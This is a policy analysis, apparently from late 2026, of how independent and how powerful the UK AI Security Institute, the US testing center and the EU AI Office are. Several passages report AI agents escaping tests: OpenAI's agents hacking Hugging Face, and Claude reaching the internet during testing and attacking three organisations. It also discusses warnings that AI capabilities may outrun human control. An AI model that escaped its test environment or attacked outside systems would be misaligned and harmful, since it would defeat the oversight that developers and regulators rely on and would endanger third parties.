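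The institute's practical loss also varied by model. ITPro linked the request to models the two companies launched on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, so it loses time and the chance to get flaws fixed before launch. Mythos 5.1 went only to selected partners, so the institute could not test it.

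On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. A Reuters report on the news, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or either company. The next day Narayan said in a speech that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", and that the government had spent weeks in talks with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*).

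"Retain" implies that Britain had never lost access. Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, pointed out that ministers have never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. By contrast, LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* described the reversal of a White House ban after lobbying by Narayan. His speech does not show that the institute received Mythos 5.1, because the only model he named was Google's Gemini, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

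Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it reflects the timing of the news coverage more than the length of the interruption. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, and the institute may have waited even longer for that model. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

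### Would legal powers have helped?

Labour had promised such powers before it came to office. Its 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie quotes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie concedes that the case for regulation then rested on what AI might one day do, but argues that Mythos, which found thousands of unknown security flaws, has since provided the evidence.

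The proposals mix two reforms. One would give the institute a statutory basis, which the government had already promised, according to a 2025 statement by the campaign group ControlAI. The other would give a public body power over developers. ControlAI wants a regulator that licenses them, oversees the largest computing projects and prohibits certain capabilities, such as a model copying itself without permission. If a government carried out only the first reform, the institute's duties would be secure, but it would still depend on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

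By December 2026 the government had done neither. In May Narayan had told the Commons, in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief, that the government preferred to regulate AI where people use it, which means leaving a medical system to the health regulator, for example. Pressure grew over the summer after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked Narayan in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's promise in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary" commits him to very little.

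A right of access would have given the institute more leverage over a reluctant company, but much less over the White House. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but it could not oblige Washington to let the model leave the US early. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might launch later in Britain. A British sales condition would have had no effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

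Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and develop ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. Several other national institutes already use the institute's open-source testing software, Inspect. The first suggestion would need a political decision to widen the remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the technical staff. It would also not remove the need for early access, because a government that wants to know about a dangerous model before its release has to get hold of the model.

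### The November letter as a test of influence

The AI Security Institute publishes research but shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. Its first public overview of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came after two years of testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

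*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated Sunday 29 November 2026, was an exception. Burnham quoted it the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, and the institute published it that afternoon at his request.

The directors wrote mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain", but believed that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

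Some of this rested on the institute's own measurements. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

Burnham adopted the directors' conclusion almost word for word. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He gave the institute the job of publishing proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. (It already coordinates the network of institutes.)

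The letter is strong evidence of the institute's access to power, since few testing bodies can expect a head of government to read out their conclusions within a day. It is less clear whether the letter changed Burnham's mind. He had promoted the institute at the United Nations in September, and Narayan had announced in October that AI would be a central focus of the G20 presidency. The letter strengthened the scientific argument for a policy that Burnham was already pursuing, and even then he only asked the companies to be transparent.

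It is an even weaker test of independence, because the warning suited the prime minister and he asked for its publication. A letter telling him that his own plans were unsafe would have been a much better test.

### Six answers on independence

The questions are those that apply to any safety institute, and the answers describe the UK institute in December 2026.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it have a statutory basis? | No. Ministers changed its remit in 2025 and its host in 2026 by announcement. |
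| Who appoints and removes its head? | The government. No statute gives the directors a fixed term. |
| Who sets its budget, and for how long? | Ministers. Funding for several years gives it some security, but no law guarantees the money. |
| Who decides what it publishes? | The institute publishes research, but ministers decide how much to disclose about tests of particular models. |
| Does it have a legal right to access models? | No. It relies on developers' goodwill and, since September 2026, visibly on Washington's as well. |
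| Does its host also promote the AI industry? | Yes. The Cabinet Office leads on AI strategy and shares control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI firms. |

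## What did a home in a standards agency mean for the US center?

The US center has belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, since its founding. But by December 2026 it had its third name and second mandate, and it had lacked a permanent director since July. NIST gave the center technical credibility and good relations with AI companies, but no legal powers, little money and little influence in Washington.

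### A measurement agency that does not regulate

NIST works out how to measure things accurately and helps other organisations agree on standards. It calibrates instruments, accredits laboratories and keeps a public database of software flaws. A food laboratory can buy peanut butter of known composition from NIST to check its equipment.

NIST cannot fine an AI company or take a model off the market. Private bodies write most technical standards in the United States, with companies taking part, and NIST contributes research and advice. In a report on AI standards, NIST calls this the country's "private sector-led approach". Companies follow NIST's guidance because they find it useful, or because a customer or regulator asks them to.

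### Why the Biden administration chose NIST

NIST had already published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems, in January 2023. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced models. The Commerce Department announced the new institute two days later.

Speed probably mattered too. A new regulator would have needed an act of Congress, but the commerce secretary could set up a unit inside NIST on her own authority. Developers also had less to fear from showing an unreleased model to an agency that could not punish them. Both reasons are inferences from the circumstances.

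The center adopted NIST's practice of publishing a draft, inviting comments and revising. Its first major guideline covered how developers can prevent misuse of powerful models. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 companies, sent its comments, *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), to the center's director, Elizabeth Kelly, that September. NIST later released a second draft. This method lets the people who will use a guideline correct it, but each round takes months, and the models change in the meantime.

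The center also gathered a consortium of outside organisations to help with the research. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki article, puts membership at more than 280, including major AI developers. NIST could not demand access to models, so the center had to negotiate for it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary access agreements in August 2024, and the center and the UK institute then jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That November, the US hosted the first meeting of the international network and was its first chair.

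### Congress pays for the center but has not created it

No law establishes the center or lists its duties. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that the center has no authorization. Congress has funded it every year, but only an authorization, not a spending bill, would settle what the center is for and guarantee that it will exist the following year.

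A law established NIST, and the Senate confirms its director, but the units inside the agency do not have the same legal protection. A commerce secretary can rename the center or give it new tasks without asking Congress, and Howard Lutnick did both in June 2025.

### What changed in June 2025

The administration had first considered a milder change. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the new name would keep the word "safety". One of the sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged.

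Lutnick dropped "safety" from the body's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce kept the center inside NIST. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes his complaint in the department's statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

| Subject | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
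|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Guidance for developers, for instance on preventing misuse | Guidance on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, with the center as industry's main contact in government for testing |
| Risks | Serious threats to national security, the economy, or public health and safety | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons |
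| Foreign AI | Not a stated priority | Assess rivals' models, look for hidden backdoors and track international competition |
| Other countries | Build a network of institutes with compatible testing methods | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of standards |

The center's daily work changed less than the tone of the announcement suggests. The center still wrote guidance, negotiated for access and tested models. The larger changes were in foreign policy. A body ordered to secure American dominance is less convincing when it compares American models with Chinese ones, however good its tests are.

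A month later the White House's AI Action Plan gave the center another task of this kind, which was to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, quotes the instruction in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026).

### Three heads in four months

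Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge of the center in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House had asked him to resign, in a story Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

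The removal is well established, but the motive is unclear. Some officials, whom the Journal did not name, thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic at the time. In August Khanna was still asking Lutnick for an explanation.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising the deputy commerce secretary, took over the same month. He resigned in July. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Khanna's letter refers to public reporting that the White House had pushed Fall out too, but the department called his departure a resignation.

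Raman then became acting director of the center while also running NIST, about two weeks after NIST had announced his confirmation. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release and test them in classified settings. NIST had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

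By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none.

The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The Journal, citing unnamed sources, reports that White House officials had told the center to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. Neither account suggests that the agreements ended.

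### Did the center stop publishing?

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. In it, he asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). He assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. The center already did similar work, but the order did not put it in charge.

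The next week the Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The center kept testing models internally. The Journal's sources, again unnamed, also said that some officials resented Cairncross's growing role and that OpenAI had been urging the administration to preserve the center's power.

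*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) describes a letter of 30 June in which Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He noted that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd was responding to press reports, so his letter is not separate evidence that the instruction existed.

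If it did exist, it did not stop NIST from publishing an assessment on 17 July of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable model of that kind at its release. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier. Later in July the center and the UK institute reported on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyber-attacks.

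However, the published assessments had become narrower. Khanna complained that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had asked for this coverage in its own plan.

In early December, NIST's news list included two documents from the center. One was a draft guide on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The other was advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

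The center seems to have stopped publishing findings about American models, which are the ones it can examine before release. A guide to testing names no company, and a critical report on a Chinese model suits an administration that wants to beat China. The White House has much more reason to worry about a critical report on an American model, which the public also has more reason to read.

### A new name and a line to the White House

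In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and NIST adopted the term. By the end of the month it had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). The center was renamed for a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it kept its mandate. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

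The politics around the center were changing faster. In late September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary pact at the White House and agreed to work with independent auditors. Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

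On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

If the story is right, the center's formal position has not changed, and its staff still work for NIST. The center is neither legally independent nor directly under the Commerce Department, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". This status made the informal request easy to make, because nobody had to change a law or an organisation chart.

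### What $10 million a year buys

The center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. The center can spread the loan over two years, giving it about $15 million this year.

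The loan largely explains why comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The ratio is nearly nine to one counting only the center's $10 million, and about six to one with the loan included.

Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the center, which would mean the center has about 30. The center's staff include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Transformer considers the team among the strongest technical groups in Washington, but the center has trouble hiring more people like him. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the center "can certainly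 benefit from more resources".

### The export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Anthropic withdrew the models from the public altogether. The department's decision was an unusually good test of the center's influence, because the center is part of the department and exists to find out how dangerous models are, which was the question the decision depended on.

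The center had relevant knowledge. Its staff seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, Transformer reports, and Fall had received a briefing on what it could do. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks. Politico's list of officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos includes Lutnick and his under secretary for industry and security, but not Fall.

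Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to restore access. Lau and colleagues note that it lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the center's results may have swayed some officials who saw them. Those results are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the ban, its reversal or neither. Still, the evidence is consistent with the center supplying information but having no say in how others use it.

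The center sat within NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has the power to restrict exports. The center could give the bureau evidence, but neither the bureau nor anyone else in the government had a legal duty to consider it.

The center's influence on developers was also hard to see. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. According to Transformer, neither lists any from the US center. The center may have shared its findings privately, especially if they were classified. In that case its work could be better than its public record suggests, but the center would get little credit for it.

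In August, five Democratic senators called the administration's handling of access to new models "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for rules set in law. By then the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models but had not said publicly what was in it.

### Would a law help?

The proposal that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with supporters from both parties (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name.

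The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, says the section on the center would expire five years after the bill became law.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June. Members added work on standards for AI agents and on the automation of AI research. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered but then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also offered and withdrew an amendment on hiring more technical experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew one on loan repayment.

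The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer gives a more technical reason for the withdrawals. House rules keep such a bill within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

The $100 million figure had come from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would authorize that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. It would also move the center out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and have it license the private organizations that audit AI developers. Licensing auditors would bring the center much closer to regulation than anything it has done so far.

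According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills rather than filing it as one, and the Science Committee approved those in its jurisdiction. The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hoped would get a hearing in November. Many Democrats opposed another part of the draft, which would override state laws on AI development for three years.

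None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. On 17 September Obernolte said that none had reached the House floor and he might combine them for a vote in December. AIP's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, shows no action on that bill after the committee's vote in June. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

A law would help secure the center's mandate, but it would not automatically have prevented the events of 2026. To stop a White House from removing the director after four days or holding back reports, Congress would also have to set a fixed term for the director and require the reports to be published.

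### Should the center leave NIST?

H.R. 9363 also calls for a study of whether the center should move to another office in Commerce or become a standalone agency within the department. Two unnamed people told Transformer that some lawmakers had discussed moving it out of Commerce, to the Department of Energy, War or State.

The argument for moving the center out of the Commerce Department is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. The Energy Department has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, and it would suit a center that needs classified knowledge and a lot of computing power. The War Department has more expertise in military uses of AI, and the State Department has more in diplomacy.

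The main argument for keeping the center at NIST is that, as a civilian body, it could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the Journal that this would be unlikely to continue if security agencies had more control. Companies also know NIST and have worked with it for years. The center might get better facilities in the Department of Energy or the Department of War but lose much of its audience.

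The president would still have power over the center if it moved elsewhere in the executive branch, and most of the reported pressure in 2026 came from the White House. The energy and commerce secretaries both work for the president. A separate agency would have its own budget line and head, but it would face the same pressure unless a law protected that head.

### The case for being closer to the president

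Some people told the Associated Press that the informal line to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of June support them. The executive order gave the new benchmarking work to other agencies, a national security memo that month left the center out of its section on AI threats, and Fall was absent from the most important talks. Staff with direct access to the White House might at least get their results read before a decision. Britain's example also offers some support, since its institute had close ties to the prime minister's office from the start and has far more money.

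Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The worry has some basis, given what officials reportedly did to the center's reports in June. The Office of the National Cyber Director had also reportedly asked companies to withhold models from British testers. In November it refused to release key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

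The British comparison is also less encouraging than it looks. When the UK institute's directors wrote a worrying letter to the prime minister in November, he had it published. The US center lacked influence over the White House, which already had plenty of control over it in 2026. An informal reporting line could provide some influence, but it doesn't guarantee the center a seat at meetings or any funding, and the White House can end it at any time. The center's budget was still $10 million when the Associated Press reported the arrangement.

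### The six questions in December 2026

| Question | Answer for the US center |
|---|---|
| Does it have a statutory basis? | No. H.R. 9363 would give it one, but Congress has not passed the bill. |
| Who appoints and removes its head? | The administration. No law fixes the director's term, and the White House removed one director after four days. |
| Who sets its budget, and for how long? | Congress, one year at a time. It has provided $10 million a year since 2024. |
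| Who decides what it publishes? | Formally NIST. According to unnamed sources, White House officials halted its assessments in June 2026, though some on Chinese models appeared in July. |
| Does it have a legal right to access models? | No. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers. |
| Does its host also promote the AI industry? | Yes. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and the center itself has the task of ensuring US dominance of AI standards. |

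## What changes when the testing body is also the regulator, as in the EU?

In the EU, a developer that refuses the testers risks a fine. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a legal right to examine general-purpose AI models on the European market. The British and American institutes have no such right. But the EU's testers work several levels down in a political institution that also promotes European AI, and anything a developer shows them could later count against that developer. The only new power the Commission is known to have used so far is the mildest, asking questions.

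### Where the testers sit

The EU created an AI Office instead of a safety institute. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy, which is roughly the Commission's equivalent of a ministry. The decision took effect on 21 February, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, because the Commission wanted to start preparing for the law at once. DG CONNECT had to staff the office largely from its own ranks. The operating money came from the Digital Europe Programme, which also funds efforts to encourage the use of AI.

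One of the office's six units, AI Safety, oversees the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Matthieu Delescluse heads that unit and reports to Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office. Roberto Viola, DG CONNECT's director-general, ranks above her, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. Viola answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology and an executive vice-president of the Commission.

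The law protects the power to test models better than it protects the office that does the testing. According to a note in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every mention of the office as a mention of the Commission. Article 88, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, obliges the Commission to entrust this work to the office but leaves the Commission free to organise itself. A future commissioner could therefore merge the safety unit into another one without changing the law. Removing the power to test models would require the European Parliament and the member states to amend the law.

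### What the Commission can demand

The powers cover all general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced ones have extra duties, because those models may pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 92* covers evaluations, *Article 93* covers corrective measures and *Article 101* covers fines.

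| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents and other information on compliance | It must give its purpose and set a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, with access through a software interface or other means, including source code | The information was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate; the office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit |
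| Measures (Article 93) | Request that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to answer the preliminary findings |

A developer that ignores a request under the third power also risks a fine. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also gives a lower limit of 1% for developers that withhold information or access, but Article 101 lists both offences under the 3% limit. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

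Amendments that took effect in July 2026, just before these powers began, widened the Commission's remit. They made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes the exceptions, which include law enforcement and some financial firms. Where it is the sole supervisor, the office can also question people and inspect a company's premises.

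### How a legal right differs from voluntary access

Unlike an institute with a voluntary agreement, the Commission can set a deadline and fine a developer that misses it. In spring 2026, before the Commission's powers had begun, the UK institute got Anthropic's Mythos model through goodwill, but the Commission did not get it. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament who had asked about Mythos that access to models would "become mandatory" in August where necessary. Pisonero Hernández reports the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* and adds that Anthropic had by then offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

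However, the Commission cannot use its legal right to inspect every new model routinely. It needs one of the grounds in Article 92 and must state its reasons in writing. An institute with a good voluntary relationship with a developer can start testing the day the model arrives, without meeting these requirements.

Timing is a bigger problem. Developers have to notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so it should hear about the model before release. But a Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during a model's test phase unless the model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission cannot demand access for pre-deployment testing, which is the most useful thing voluntary agreements provide. The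 Act would also do little about models that nobody offers in Europe, such as Mythos 5.1.

### From friendly talks to formal questions

Developers' duties under the law began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers explain how they assess and reduce risks. Most of the developers concerned also signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the law's requirements. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

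The Commission presented the start of enforcement as a modest change. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it wrote that the dialogues would remain its "first tool of choice" and that it would use formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

The AI Office began using its investigatory powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

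According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Those companies are good evidence for giving a regulator legal powers, since a year of informal invitations had not persuaded them to cooperate.

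Three weeks is quick by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened proceedings against X within months of the first duties taking effect, and then against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Even so, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

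### The questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The first serious case involves AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

On 9 October Virkkunen called a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel of outside experts and raised the incidents there. She later confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the Commission was looking into both companies. Punto Informatico called this an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information".

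The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. The French site KultureGeek reports in *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* that the Commission sent each developer two requests and received their replies on 24 November.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. The spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

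The Commission will have to show that the Act applies, because the law exempts some research and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. The unnamed official argues that a model comes under the Act once it leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research.

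The second argument seems stronger because it relies on a duty that applies while the riskiest models are still being developed, so the Commission would not have to prove an effect on the market. But both companies had disclosed their first incidents by 31 July, two days before the Commission had any enforcement powers. The companies' lawyers will probably raise this timing, though it may not protect the companies, since the duties had applied for a year by then.

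### Forty people and sixty advisers

Published counts of the safety unit range from about 35 people to "over 40". Stan (2026) gives 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gives 37. Virkkunen told Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* describes 38 "additional" people, but these are almost certainly the unit's existing staff.

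By any of these counts, the unit is smaller than CSIS expected in 2024 and less than half the size of the UK institute. The Swedish site Dagens PS estimates in *EU blir världens AI-polis* that the unit probably needs more than 150 people. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 by 2030.

Hiring has been slow, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes to low pay, long procedures and pressure to recruit from across the member states. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported the appointment in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Sioli ran the unit in the meantime. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but tportal notes that he had not worked directly on AI safety.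 The British and American institutes recruited some of their leaders from the AI safety field.

The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty even longer. The adviser is supposed to keep the office's work scientifically rigorous, especially its testing. The Commission was still looking for someone in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025). It announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, only when enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

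The Commission makes up for some of this with outside experts. In June 2026 it appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel for two years, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to test a model. The Commission can also appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

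This arrangement gives the Commission access to people it could not hire and makes it harder for a commissioner to quietly ignore a danger. Outside experts can run a test for a few weeks, but the Commission needs permanent staff to decide what to test, judge the results and defend them in court. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators anywhere are qualified to assess frontier models. The office was also seeking about 40 more contract staff in September, including technology specialists and lawyers, according to Forkast.

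### Does the power to punish improve the testing?

A regulator can act on what its testers find. The European Commission can require a developer to fix a flaw and, if the developer refuses, have the model taken off the European market. The UK institute has to rely on developers to fix flaws voluntarily.

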